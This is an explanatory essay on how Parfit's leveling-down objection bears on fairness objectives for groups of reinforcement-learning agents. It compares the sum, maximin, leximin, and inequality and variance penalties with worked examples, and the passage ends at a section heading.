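# The leveling-down objection to maximin and leximin objectives for groups of AI agents

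## How are many agents' returns combined into one objective?

The leveling-down objection to rules that value equality is that they can count a change as an improvement even when it makes some people worse off and nobody better off. The best-known version comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who had human societies in mind. Engineers who train groups of AI agents face a related problem, because training needs a single score to improve, but each agent produces a separate result. Two rules for combining those results, maximin and leximin, put the worst-off agent first.

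Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error. The program acts, receives a number called a reward, and adjusts its policy (its rule for choosing actions) to collect more reward. *Introduction to Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Herrmann and Abel, 2025) describes the multi-agent version as the search for optimal policies for two or more artificial agents in a shared environment. The usual model is a Markov game, set out in *Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Dodwadmath and Maghsudi, 2025). At each time step, every agent picks an action, the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on all the agents' actions, and each agent receives its own reward. One agent's choices can therefore raise or lower another's rewards.

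An agent's return is the total reward it collects over an episode, meaning one run of the task:

$$R_i = \sum_t \gamma^t \, r_i(s_t, a_t)$$

Here $r_i(s_t, a_t)$ is agent $i$'s reward at step $t$, which depends on the state and on every agent's action, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. *Altruism and Fair Objective in Mixed-Motive Markov games* (Xu, Braud and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition for runs that never end, with $\gamma$ below 1. If episodes have a fixed length, a designer can set $\gamma$ to 1 and add up the rewards. Most environments involve chance, so the same policies can produce different returns on different runs. The expected return is the average over many episodes.

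Ten agents produce a list of ten returns, and it is often unclear which of two such lists is better. A welfare function ranks the lists by giving each a single score, which *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes as a measure of social desirability. In some research, one agent serves several users and there is a return for each user, but the mathematics is the same. When each list has only one return, the returns can be compared directly. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, checks every multi-agent concept by setting the number of agents to one, in which case the sum of the returns equals the smallest return.

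### The sum

The simplest welfare function adds the returns:

$$W_{\text{sum}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i$$

Cooperative multi-agent learning normally relies on the sum of the agents' returns or on one reward common to all agents, according to *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2020). *The Difference Principle Would Not Be Chosen behind the Veil of Ignorance* (Gustafsson, 2018) recounts a serious argument for using the sum, which goes back to the economist John Harsanyi. Someone with an equal chance of being any member of the group does best, in expectation, under the rule that maximizes average well-being. In a group of fixed size, the outcome with the highest average also has the highest sum.

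The problem with the sum is that it doesn't account for how the total is divided among the agents. Endriss (2010) points out in *Lecture Notes on Fair Division* that the sum ranks an outcome with 101 for one agent and 0 for the other above one with 50 for each. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2023) give a similar example in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning*, where the sum ranks 10 and 0 above 4 and 4.

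Fan and colleagues also imagine how this might happen in practice. A logistics company deploys an agent that maximizes completed deliveries. The agent learns to concentrate on clusters of addresses, where deliveries are easy, and service elsewhere gets worse. When the engineers raise the reward for the neglected addresses, the agent neglects different ones. A similar problem can arise between agents of unequal ability. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* (2019) observes that the learning methods of its day pursued only efficiency, so more capable agents collected more reward, and that a higher total reward does not make an outcome fairer.

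Whether this is a defect depends on what the returns measure. If they count the parcels each robot carries, and customers are unaffected by which robot carries theirs, nobody is wronged when one robot's return is zero. It is a defect when each return measures how well the system serves a particular person, because a zero then means that the system does not serve that person at all.

### Maximin, leximin and inequality penalties

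Maximin ignores everything except the lowest return:

$$W_{\min} = \min_i R_i$$

Dodwadmath and Maghsudi illustrate it with a small game. Two players each choose between a film and a ballet. If both go to the film, player X gets 2 and player Y gets 1. If both go to the ballet, the payoffs are reversed, and if they split up, neither gets anything. Whoever chooses first gets their favourite, because the other does best by following. If X always chooses first, the undiscounted returns over ten rounds are 20 for X and 10 for Y. If the players take turns choosing first, each gets 15. Taking turns raises the minimum from 10 to 15 and leaves the sum at 30. Maximin therefore helps the worse-off player here without lowering the total, which is the most favourable case for it.

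Maximin comes from the political philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which requires inequalities to work "to the greatest benefit of the least advantaged", in the wording of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Argument for the Difference Principle and the Four Stage Sequence*. Rawls meant the principle for a society's basic institutions, and by the least advantaged he meant a class of fully cooperating members, so applying it to a single faulty machine goes well beyond its original use.

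Maximin is also the name of a rule for choice under uncertainty, which picks the option whose worst possible outcome is the least bad. Rawls (1974), in *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion*, called the two rules "very different things". The rule for distribution compares agents within an outcome, whereas the rule for choice compares the possible outcomes of one option. The minimum over agents is also a limiting case of prioritarian weighting, which gives a gain more weight the lower the recipient's own level. *α-fair heterogeneous agent reinforcement learning* (2026) obtains the minimum by letting the strength of that weighting grow without limit.

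Leximin starts out like maximin and keeps going when there is a tie. Sort each list of returns from lowest to highest and write $R_{(1)} \le R_{(2)} \le \dots \le R_{(n)}$. Then leximin ranks $R$ above $R'$ exactly when, for some position $k$,

$$R_{(k)} > R'_{(k)} \quad \text{and} \quad R_{(j)} = R'_{(j)} \ \text{for all } j < k$$

Maximin scores the sorted lists of returns 1, 7, 8 and 1, 3, 5 equally because both have a minimum of 1. Leximin breaks the tie by comparing the second-lowest returns, and it ranks the first list higher because 7 is greater than 3, without comparing the third values. Since leximin compares returns by their position in the sorted lists, the agent with the second-lowest return need not be the same in both outcomes.

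Leximin ranks lists of returns, but when returns can be any real numbers, no function assigns each list a single score that reproduces the ranking, a result that Endriss takes from the economist Hervé Moulin. Strictly speaking, leximin is therefore an ordering rather than a welfare function. A designer who needs a number to train on can approximate it with a weighted sum of the sorted returns, giving weight 1 to the lowest, a small number $\varepsilon$ to the next, $\varepsilon^2$ to the one after, and so on. The resulting ranking approaches leximin as $\varepsilon$ shrinks towards zero. Weighted sums that give lower returns at least as much weight as higher ones are known as generalized Gini welfare functions. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that they include both maximin (all the weight on the lowest return) and the average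 (equal weights).

An inequality penalty takes a different route. It leaves the sum in place and subtracts something for the spread of the returns:

$$W_{\text{pen}} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} R_i - \lambda \, D(R)$$

$D(R)$ is a measure of spread, such as the gap between the highest and lowest returns, and $\lambda$ sets how much total return the designer is willing to give up to reduce it. Using that gap, the outcome with 10 and 0 scores $10 - 10\lambda$, and the outcome with 4 and 4 scores 8. The sum alone ranks the first outcome higher, but the penalty reverses that ranking once $\lambda$ exceeds 0.2. Unlike the formulas for maximin and leximin, this one contains a term for inequality.

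Another measure of spread is the coefficient of variation, the standard deviation divided by the mean. *Cooperation and Fairness in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) used its reciprocal, applied to the distances that agents travelled, to measure fairness in a navigation task. The proposed model was on average 21% fairer and 7% less efficient than one trained on the most efficient assignments. *Learning Fair Policies in Decentralized Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* warns that the coefficient does not guarantee efficiency, because it is zero whether every agent has a return of 10 or every agent has a return of 1.

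All of these objectives assume that one agent's return means the same as another's, which is a strong assumption when a designer has written the reward functions. Endriss notes that multiplying one agent's utility by a constant can change which agent is worst off, and so which outcome maximin selects. The choice of zero matters too. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (2021) lists a version of the minimum for two bargaining agents that first subtracts a baseline from each agent's value. If two agents have returns of 5 and 3 and baselines of 4 and 0, their gains are 1 and 3, so the agent with the higher return counts as worse off.

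### Weak and strong Pareto

*A Class of Practical and Acceptable Social Welfare Orderings* (Sakamoto, 2025) states two conditions for testing whether a welfare function respects improvements. *On the construction and representation of social welfare orders* (2026) uses the same two.

Weak Pareto requires that an outcome better for every agent must score higher: if $R_i > R'_i$ for all $i$, then $W(R) > W(R')$.

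Strong Pareto requires an outcome that is better for at least one agent and worse for none to score higher. Formally, if $R_i \ge R'_i$ for all $i$, and $R_j > R'_j$ for some $j$, then $W(R) > W(R')$. Fan and colleagues call this condition monotonicity.

Any objective that satisfies strong Pareto also satisfies weak Pareto. Strong Pareto requires returns of 3 and 1 to score higher than returns of 2 and 1, but weak Pareto does not, because the second agent has not gained.

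Both conditions compare each agent only with itself, so they avoid the problem of units and zero points. This makes them hard to reject but also weak, since an outcome that gives everything to one agent can satisfy both.

### Ten agents and four outcomes

In this example, a group has ten agents, nine capable and one faulty. The group has four possible outcomes, and each number below is a guaranteed return on a common scale.

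| Outcome | Each of the nine capable agents | The faulty agent | Sum | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 | 91 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1.1 | 19.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 2 | 1 | 19 | 1 |
| D | 0.9 | 0.9 | 9 | 0.9 |

It is easy to run together three complaints that someone might make about a move away from A.

All ten agents have equal returns in D, but every agent is worse off than in A. The nine capable agents drop from 10 to 0.9, and the faulty one drops from 1 to 0.9. An objective that scores D above A therefore violates weak Pareto, and so strong Pareto as well.

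In C, each of the nine loses 8 and the faulty agent stays at 1. Weak Pareto does not apply, because one return is unchanged. Strong Pareto does apply and requires A to score strictly higher than C, so even an objective that scores them equally violates it.

The moves from A to D and from A to C are both leveling down, because each reduces inequality by making some or all agents worse off and none better off. The move from A to B is not leveling down, because the faulty agent gains 0.1, but it looks almost as bad, because the nine capable agents lose a total of 72. Since one agent gains, an objective can score B above A without violating either Pareto condition.

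Anyone who objects to B therefore needs a further principle for weighing one agent's gain against other agents' losses. One candidate is Sakamoto's aggregation principle, which says that one person's tiny loss should not take priority over great gains for everyone else. Moving from B back to A lowers the faulty agent's return by 0.1 and raises each of the others' by 8, so A is better under this principle. But Sakamoto also presents a non-aggregation principle that has its own appeal, which says that a great gain for one badly-off person should take priority over tiny losses for many. If the faulty agent's return rose from 1 to 8 while the others' fell from 10 to 9.9, many people would accept the trade.

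Sakamoto proves that no consistent ranking satisfies weak Pareto together with both a minimal version of non-aggregation and a version of aggregation that lets some fixed number of gainers outweigh one loser. The proof starts with a few poor people and many rich ones. Non-aggregation permits a series of changes, each of which gives one poor person a large gain and every rich person a small loss. Aggregation then permits further changes, each of which takes a little from one poor person and gives more than that to each member of a batch of the rich. With suitable numbers, each poor person's small losses add up to more than their one large gain. The rich also finish below where they started, because each of them lost a little for every poor person helped and gained only once. Each step is acceptable under one principle or the other, but the final outcome is worse than the original for everybody.

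## What is Parfit's leveling-down objection, and does it succeed?

Almost nobody would recommend moving the ten agents from outcome A to outcome D, where they have equal returns but are all worse off. Parfit's objection concerns whether the equality in D makes it better than A in any respect. Parfit (1995), in *Equality or Priority?*, argued that many egalitarians have to say that it does. Parfit (1997), in *Equality and Priority*, made the case again at about half the length.

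Parfit compares outcomes that contain the same people, and he assumes that nobody deserves more than anyone else. He gives each person a number for how well off they are. Each unit is an equal benefit, so going from 99 to 100 is as large a gain as going from 9 to 10. The numbers therefore can't stand for money, since the same sum usually does more for a poor person than for a rich one. Parfit also warns that the numbers look more precise than well-being is. Agents' returns are exact, so his arithmetic applies to agents more easily than his moral claims do.

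### Telic and deontic egalitarians

A telic egalitarian believes that inequality is bad in itself, at least when the worse-off are not to blame for it. A deontic egalitarian believes that we should sometimes aim for equality for some other moral reason, for example because people who produce something together might have a right to equal shares. On the deontic view, injustice lies in how someone acted, not in the resulting pattern. The two views therefore disagree about inequalities that nobody caused, such as differences in health or talent at birth. A telic egalitarian can regret these, but a deontic egalitarian sees no injustice in them because nobody did anything wrong.

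Many people dislike inequality because of its effects, such as the envy it can cause or the power it can give some people over others. To set those effects aside, Parfit imagines a world in which nobody has yet crossed the Atlantic and neither half of the population knows that the other exists. In one version, half the people have a well-being of 100 and half have 200. In another, everyone has 145. The unequal world has a higher average (150 against 145), and its inequality harms nobody. Anyone who still thinks that world is worse because of its inequality must believe that inequality is bad in itself.

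Telic egalitarians also disagree about whether anything besides equality matters. Parfit uses three outcomes to distinguish their views. The averages, gaps and minimums below are calculated from his figures.

| Outcome | Average | Gap | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone at 150 | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Half at 199, half at 200 | 199.5 | 1 | 199 |
| Half at 101, half at 200 | 150.5 | 99 | 101 |

A pure egalitarian, who cares only about equality, ranks "everyone at 150" first, while a utilitarian, who cares only about the total, ranks it last. Parfit expects most pluralist egalitarians, who care about both, to rank it in the middle, because they would accept a gap of 1 to raise the average by 49.5 but not a gap of 99 to raise it by 0.5.

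Maximin produces the same order as these pluralists, because the minimums are 199, 150 and 101, but its formula has no term for equality. Two people, or two objectives, can produce the same rankings in an example on different grounds.

Pluralists have no formula for the trade-off. Parfit asks how high N must be before "half at N, half at 200" is better than "everyone at 150", and he thinks this is hard to answer for some range of N, such as 120 to 150. An engineer who writes an inequality penalty has to answer it exactly. For example, if the score is the average minus a quarter of the gap, the two outcomes tie when N is 133⅓.

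### What egalitarians have to admit

Telic egalitarians believe that inequality is bad in itself, so they must count its disappearance as an improvement in one respect, however it comes about. If a natural disaster leaves the better-off as badly off as everyone else and helps nobody, telic egalitarians must still call it, in one way, a change for the better. They must say the same about blinding everyone who can see, with no benefit to the blind. Parfit finds these implications hard to accept, and he calls the appeal to such cases the Levelling Down Objection.

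Parfit contrasts blinding the sighted with a case in which all children are born as twins, one sighted and one blind, and surgeons always transplant one eye from the sighted twin to the blind one. He is inclined to think that this policy would be justified. Losing an eye is a serious harm to the sighted twin, but the blind twin gains sight. Destroying the eyes of the sighted would produce the same equality but benefit nobody.

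Parfit's objection is that leveling down is not an improvement in any respect. He does not say that egalitarians must recommend blinding people, or even that they must think the disaster good on balance, since a pluralist can say that the loss of well-being far outweighs the gain in equality.

Parfit also distinguishes strong from moderate egalitarians by how they rank outcomes overall. For example, one outcome might have everyone at 100, and another might have half at 100 and half at 200. A strong egalitarian may hold that the second outcome is worse all things considered, although nobody is worse off in it. A moderate egalitarian always ranks the second outcome higher, but still considers its inequality a flaw.

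Parfit rejects the criticism that the moderate position is trivial because equality never outweighs other considerations. When a change increases inequality without hurting anyone, the inequality must come from somebody's gain, so a large loss of equality usually requires a large benefit. But when a change would hurt some people, equality can outweigh a higher average. A moderate may prefer everyone at 100 to half the people at 70 and half at 200, even though the average in the second case is 135.

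The word "usually" is needed because of a possible exception, which Parfit credits to the philosopher Shelly Kagan, in which a very few people become much better off than everyone else. On some measures, such as the gap between the highest and lowest returns, the loss of equality is then large and the gain in well-being is small. Suppose that one agent has a return of 10 and nine have returns of 1. Bringing the first agent down to 1 lowers the sum by 9 and closes a gap of 9, so an objective that subtracts $\lambda$ times the gap from the sum favours leveling down if $\lambda$ exceeds 1. If nine agents have 10 and one has 1, leveling down lowers the sum by 81 and closes the same gap, so $\lambda$ would have to exceed 9. Parfit prefers measures that compare people with the average, or with everyone better off than they are, because he thinks the loss of equality in Kagan's case is not great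 on those measures.

### Why pluralism isn't an escape

Parfit held that the objection applies even to a moderate egalitarian, who never prefers the leveled-down outcome. He took this position in the lecture and in the 1997 article, and defended it at more length later. *Another Defence of the Priority View* (Parfit 2012) says that a moral theory can be wrong about which facts make an outcome better, even if its overall verdicts are right. For example, a theory might count a victim's red hair as a tiny point in favour of harming them, but always let other considerations outweigh it. That theory would be mistaken even though nobody would act differently because of it.

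The 2012 version of the objection also uses a harsher case, in which everyone loses, not only the better-off as in the disaster. Those who had more lose more, until all are equally badly off. For example, if some people have good eyesight and others are partly blind, the telic egalitarian must see something good in everyone becoming completely blind.

Parfit suggests that people who recoil from leveling down may have misdescribed their own beliefs, thinking they valued equality when they wanted resources to go to the people who had least. The two aims recommend the same thing in most real disputes about redistribution, but they differ when equality can be achieved only by leveling down.

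### Can an outcome be better if it is better for nobody?

Temkin's *Equality, Priority, and the Levelling Down Objection* offers the most direct defence of telic egalitarianism. He traces much of the objection's force to a principle he calls the Slogan, which holds that one situation cannot be worse or better than another in any respect if there is nobody for whom it is worse or better in any respect. The words "in any respect" are essential because moderate egalitarians already agree that leveling down is not better overall, so a weaker principle would not challenge their view.

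Temkin then looks for cases in which the Slogan fails, including one from Parfit's earlier work. A generation can use up its resources and have children now, or conserve its resources and have different children a few years later. If it lives for today, its children fare less well than the later children would have, but they are not worse off than they would otherwise have been, because they would not have existed. The parents also do better. Living for today still seems the worse policy, even though it is worse for nobody.

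Temkin's other main case concerns what people deserve, not who is born. In one afterlife, saints fare well and sinners fare badly, as each group deserves. In another, the sinners fare better than the saints, and nobody is worse off than in the first. Many people would think something is wrong with the second afterlife. The philosopher John Broome replies that the injustice is bad for the saints, so the case does have a victim. Temkin answers with a world that contains only mass murderers, all living in bliss, where the injustice seems to harm nobody. Broome responds that this world contains no injustice, because desert concerns only how people fare relative to each other. Temkin finds this implausible, since we also think punishments can be too harsh or too lenient in absolute terms.

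These cases are good evidence against the Slogan as a universal principle, but they do not show that equality is one of the exceptions. Someone can believe that murderers should not prosper, or that promises matter even when keeping them helps nobody, and still see nothing good in everyone being blind. In the lecture, Parfit conceded that the Slogan, which he calls the Person-affecting Claim, has less force than the objection and cannot strengthen it. By 2012 he had said outright that the objection does not depend on the Slogan.

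Temkin anticipated this move. He says that once we give up the Slogan, the objector is merely denying what the egalitarian asserts, and that insisting on a denial is not an argument. He argues that it is unfair for some people to be blind through no fault of their own while others can see, and that this unfairness is bad. He accepts that a world where only some are blind is in one respect worse than a world where everyone is, but says he would not blind anybody, because equality is not all that matters.

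He also points out that other ideals have terrible implications when pursued alone. Maximizing total well-being, for example, could require torturing one innocent person to give enough others a tiny benefit each. But this comparison does not help him much. The tiny benefits make people better off, and hardly anyone denies that they count for something. Parfit doubts that equality counts for anything when everyone is blind.

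Another reply to the objection is that inequality is itself bad for the people who have less, so leveling down benefits them. Parfit answers that before anyone had crossed the Atlantic, it was not bad for Europeans that people in America they had never heard of might be better off. He adds that even if inequality were bad for those who have less, leveling down could hurt them in other ways and leave them worse off overall.

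Neither side has a proof. Parfit says the objection has "great force" but is not decisive. It relies on a strong intuition about particular cases, so a telic egalitarian who does not share that intuition can reject the objection without contradiction.

### Equality that matters because of how people live together

O'Neill (2008) argues in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* that Parfit's division between telic and deontic egalitarians leaves out the most plausible ones. They object to inequality because it stigmatizes people, lets some dominate others, damages self-respect, encourages servility and spoils relations between citizens. O'Neill calls this view non-intrinsic egalitarianism. It is not telic in Parfit's sense, because it does not treat an unequal pattern as bad in itself, and it is not deontic, because it concerns how good a state of affairs is and not only what people ought to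 do.

O'Neill argues that egalitarians of all these kinds can face a version of the objection, but that none should worry much about it. He compares a society with half its people at 100 and half at 150 to one with everyone at 99. If the first is rich but ruled by a domineering class, the second may be better in one respect even though everyone is worse off. He answers the objection by saying that equality is one value among several, so being better in that respect need not settle which society is better overall.

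How good that answer is depends on what else changes when the inequality is removed. In the mildest of O'Neill's three cases, the former servants gain self-respect but lose more than that in other ways. Parfit has no reason to disagree here, since equality has had a good effect on somebody. In a harsher case, nobody gains in any respect, but relations between people are more equal. O'Neill thinks such relations can be valuable even when they are good for no particular person, which contradicts the Slogan.

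In the harshest case, half the people start at 150 and half at 100, and then everyone falls to 75. This time the leveling does not end the oppression, because two equally miserable groups take turns dominating each other. O'Neill agrees that nothing about this change is good, but he thinks the objection adds nothing of its own, because the idea that an unequal pattern is bad in itself was already implausible. That seems too quick, since counterexamples often work by making us notice that a principle was implausible. O'Neill and Parfit's objector still agree that equal numbers have no value when nothing else improves.

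O'Neill's reasons for objecting to inequality often do not apply to groups of AI agents. Delivery robots do not feel stigmatized when another robot has a higher return, so his reasons do not support equalizing their returns. If each return measures how well a system serves a particular person, his reasons could apply, but only if the difference in service affects how those people regard or treat each other. Customers who never learn about one another are more like the two populations in Parfit's example, who live on either side of an Atlantic that no one has crossed.

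Subramanian, in a 2021 chapter, argues that leveling down is a problem only for pure telic egalitarians, not pluralists. That claim is right about overall verdicts, except for those of strong egalitarians, who are pluralists but can still rank a leveled-down outcome higher. However, it does not address Parfit's complaint about reasons, which also applies to moderate egalitarians.

### Valuing equality only when it helps someone

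The most obvious repair is to say that reducing inequality is worth something only if it benefits the worse-off. Parfit describes a deontic version of this, on which we have a reason to remove inequality only when, and only because, doing so benefits the worse-off. On another version, the worse-off have a claim to rise to the level of the others, but no claim that the others come down. Neither version implies that the disaster or the blinding is good in any way.

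O'Neill calls a view that favours leveling up and never leveling down "very peculiar", and egalitarian only in an attenuated sense. He points out that the objection can also apply to deontic egalitarians, because if they hold that we have a duty to promote equal shares, they may have a reason to level down. He thinks it makes little difference whether the objection concerns what is good or what we have reason to do.

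A more practical worry is that the condition is easy to satisfy. In the example with ten agents, the move from A to C gives the faulty agent nothing, so the reduction in inequality has no value. The move from A to B harms the nine capable agents just as much, but the faulty agent gains 0.1, which meets the condition. If equality then counts in full, this trivial benefit creates a strong reason to make nine agents much worse off. A defender could make the value of equality grow with the size of the benefit, but then the benefit to the worse-off would provide most of the reason for the move, and it is less clear why equality needs to be mentioned.

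### What Parfit says about Rawls

In an appendix to the lecture, Parfit discusses maximin through Rawls's difference principle, which gives absolute priority to the worst-off group. He reads the principle as an extreme form of what he calls the Priority View, the idea that benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is. Rawls, however, applies the principle only to society's basic institutions and only alongside principles of equal liberty and opportunity.

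Rawls clearly says that inequality is just if it benefits the worst-off and unjust if it harms them. Parfit asks about the case in between. Two people could both be at some level, or one could be at that level and the other higher. Giving the extra benefit to one person neither helps nor harms the other, and it cannot be shared. Parfit finds three incompatible answers in Rawls's book. With levels of 5 and 5 in one outcome and 5 and 9 in the other, they correspond to different objectives:

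| Rawls's remark | Which outcome ranks higher? | An objective that agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Prefer equality unless both people gain | 5 and 5 | The sum minus $\lambda$ times the gap, with $\lambda$ above 1 |
| One person's improvement is no gain unless the other gains too | Neither | Maximin |
| The principle is compatible with efficiency | 5 and 9 | Leximin |

Parfit thinks the last answer is Rawls's true view. Rawls asks what people would choose if they did not know which position in society they would occupy. Such people want as much as possible for themselves in absolute terms and do not wish to hold others back. Since any of them might be the person at 9, they would not refuse the extra benefit. Parfit adds that the inconsistency matters little in practice, because Rawls often assumes that changing one group's position changes everyone else's.

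Read this way, the difference principle gives no credit to leveling down, and Parfit has a different complaint about it. He asks why, if we do not care whether some people are worse off than others, the smallest benefit to the worst-off person should count for infinitely more than much greater benefits to other people. He calls this view "implausibly extreme" when it is taken as a version of the Priority View alone. Someone might make the same complaint about choosing B over A in the example with ten agents.

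Parfit thinks the best explanation of such extreme priority for the worst-off appeals to equality again. On an argument he takes from the political philosopher Brian Barry, we begin with equal shares, because nobody deserves their natural advantages, and then allow only inequalities that are not worse for the worst-off. This gives the worst-off a veto. But defending the veto this way can create a problem that Parfit does not spell out. If we begin with equal shares because natural inequality is bad in itself, the defender is a telic egalitarian and has to accept that the leveling-down disaster is good in some way. If the reason is deontic, the defender can avoid this, but has to explain why a claim to equal shares justifies such large losses for such small gains.

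### From "better in one respect" to a single score

A training objective assigns each outcome a score, or at least a rank, and training favours higher-ranked outcomes. The objective cannot represent the judgment that an outcome is better in one respect and worse overall, so it is difficult to say whether Parfit's objection applies to it at all.

Take two agents and write the lower return as $R_{(1)}$ and the higher as $R_{(2)}$. The sum minus $\lambda$ times the gap can be rearranged:

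$$R_{(1)} + R_{(2)} - \lambda\,(R_{(2)} - R_{(1)}) = (1+\lambda)\,R_{(1)} + (1-\lambda)\,R_{(2)}$$

The left-hand side looks like pluralist egalitarianism, with one term for the total and another for inequality. The right-hand side is a weighted sum of the two returns. If $\lambda$ is 0.5 and the returns fall from 10 and 0 to 0 and 0, the sum on the left drops by 10 while the penalty shrinks from 5 to 0, so the change is better in one respect. On the right, the only change is that $0.5 \times 10$ becomes 0, and nothing improves. Both sides give a score of 5 before the change and 0 after it, and an engineer could train on either and get the same behaviour.

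Parfit's strict objection therefore applies to a designer's reasons for choosing an objective, not to the scores themselves. Those reasons still matter when the designer has to adjust the formula. A designer who thinks the gap is bad in itself has a reason to keep raising $\lambda$ as long as a gap remains. One who wants to help the worse-off agent has a reason to put more weight on the lower return, but no reason to put a negative weight on the higher one, which is what happens once $\lambda$ exceeds 1. At $\lambda = 1.5$, returns of 10 and 0 score −5 and returns of 0 and 0 score 0, so the objective now matches the strong egalitarian's overall judgment, and training will favour the outcome in which both agents have nothing.

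## Which fairness objectives can prefer an outcome that is worse for every agent?

As before, every return is guaranteed. An objective that subtracts a penalty for inequality can rank outcome D above outcome A, even though all ten agents are worse off in D. Maximin never ranks an outcome higher if it is worse for every agent.

### Maximin permits waste but never recommends it

The proof that maximin satisfies weak Pareto is short. Suppose that every agent has a higher return in $R$ than in $R'$, and let $k$ be the worst-off agent in $R$. Then

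$$\min_i R_i = R_k > R'_k \ge \min_i R'_i$$

The strict inequality holds because agent $k$, like every other agent, does better in $R$. The last step holds because no return in $R'$ is below the lowest one. Maximin therefore scores A at 1 and D at 0.9. More generally, leveling down can never raise a maximin score, because the lowest return cannot rise unless some agent's return rises.

Maximin can still be indifferent when some agents are worse off and none is better off. A and C both have a minimum of 1, so maximin ranks them equally, even though nine agents have 10 in A and only 2 in C. It therefore fails strong Pareto. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal and Gan, 2023) reaches the same conclusion for a single policy that affects several people with different reward functions. It reports that generalized Gini welfare functions and Nash welfare, which multiplies the returns together,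 satisfy strong Pareto. But the Gini family includes maximin, so only versions with a positive weight on every rank satisfy it. Nash welfare can also fail when a return is zero, because returns of 0 and 5 have the same product as returns of 0 and 3. Leximin satisfies strong Pareto because it breaks ties in the minimum by comparing the next-lowest returns, and so on up the ranking.

*What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (Hertweck, Heitz and Loi, 2024) uses an example from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt that illustrates how much waste a tie can permit. Ten people each need five units of a resource to survive, and there are forty units. Everyone dies if each person gets four units, but eight people can survive if they get five each. If survival scores 1 and death scores 0, the lowest return is always 0 because somebody dies under every possible division, so maximin ranks saving eight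 people no higher than saving nobody. If the returns count units of the resource instead, maximin chooses the equal division and everyone dies. This doesn't contradict the proof, because those returns measure resources rather than survival.

### What breaks the tie

An algorithm that uses only the minimum return learns nothing from the nine capable agents' returns unless their behaviour affects the faulty agent. When the objective is indifferent between A and C, the result of training therefore depends on details that few designers would think of as choices about fairness, such as the agents' random initial policies or which outcome the search reaches first. A small penalty on movement, which an engineer might add to save energy, would favour leaving the nine robots idle. Untrained robots usually do their jobs badly, so training will probably end in something like C more often than in A.

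Measurement error can also break a tie. Designers estimate returns from a limited number of episodes, and the faulty agent might average 1.02 in the episodes from C and 0.99 in those from A. Maximin would then favour C because of a chance difference of 0.03 and ignore a real difference of 8 for each of the other nine agents.

A simple remedy is to add a small multiple of the average return to the minimum. *Learning Fairness in Multi-Agent Systems* uses this objective as one of its baselines, with a multiple of 0.01. A then scores 1.091 and C scores 1.019, so they no longer tie. The combined objective satisfies strong Pareto, because a gain for one agent that leaves no other agent worse off raises the average and cannot lower the minimum.

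The size of the multiple affects more than how ties are broken. At 0.01, B scores 1.119 and beats A. At 0.02, A scores 1.182 and B scores 1.138, so A wins. The ranking switches at about 0.014. A designer who picked 0.01 just because it was small has decided, perhaps without noticing, that a gain of 0.1 for the faulty agent justifies a loss of 8 for each of the others.

Hertweck and colleagues describe another remedy, a method for classifiers that maximizes accuracy for the worst-served group, but only among Pareto-efficient options, where no group could do better without another doing worse. This rules out C because A is available, and the designer doesn't have to choose a multiple.

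### Penalties for variance

Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and a common way to penalize inequality is to subtract some multiple of it:

$$W_{\text{var}} = \bar{R} - \lambda \, \text{Var}(R)$$

Here $\bar{R}$ is the mean return. In A, the mean is 9.1 and the variance is 7.29. In D, the mean is 0.9 and the variance is 0. D therefore scores higher as soon as

$$0.9 > 9.1 - 7.29\lambda, \quad \text{that is,} \quad \lambda > 1.125 \text{ (approximately)}$$

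An objective with a $\lambda$ of 1.2 therefore violates weak Pareto, even though 1.2 doesn't look extreme. The threshold depends on the units of reward. Variance grows with the square of the returns, so multiplying every reward by 10 lowers the threshold to about 0.11.

Problems start at values of $\lambda$ well below the threshold. Raising one agent's return by a small amount lowers the score whenever that agent is more than $1/(2\lambda)$ above the mean. The capable agents in A are 0.9 above it, so once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.56, reducing their returns slightly raises the score. If the faulty agent is stuck at 1 and the system can give the others any return up to 10, the score is then highest when each of them gets $1 + 5/\lambda$, which is 6 if $\lambda$ is 1. At that value, A still scores higher than D, 1.81 to 0.9, so a designer who compared only those two outcomes would miss the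 problem.

However, even when an objective ranks D above A, the system will settle on D only if it has no way to raise all ten agents together. Adding the same amount to everyone's return raises the mean and leaves the variance unchanged, so a variance penalty always ranks "everyone at 1" above "everyone at 0.9". *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (2026) makes a similar argument for a model with two groups whose losses can move independently within a range. If one weight on the equality penalty left both groups worse off than another weight did, the designer could improve both groups by an equal amount, keep the gap as it was, and get a better score. Changing the weight therefore cannot hurt both groups at once in that model. This guarantee does not cover cases like the stuck agent, where nine agents lose and the tenth neither loses nor gains.

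Research on multi-agent learning uses several penalties of this type. *Fair Contracts in Principal-Agent Games with Heterogeneous Types* (2025), which studies a principal who offers contracts to learning agents, describes negative variance of wealth as the simplest fairness term that favours equal outcomes. *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) modifies a standard training algorithm to penalise disparities between agents with and without a sensitive attribute, both in the rewards they have collected and in those the algorithm predicts.

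*Procedural Fairness in Multi-Agent Bandits* (Caiata, Blair and Larson, 2026) proposes giving agents equal influence over decisions and compares this with minimizing inequality. In its setting, a system repeatedly picks one of several options, and each option gives every agent a reward between 0 and 1. If minimizing inequality is the only aim, an option that gives everyone 0 is as good as one that gives everyone 1. This objective corresponds to Parfit's pure egalitarian view, and it ranks D above A without any $\lambda$.

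### Envy and guilt as rewards

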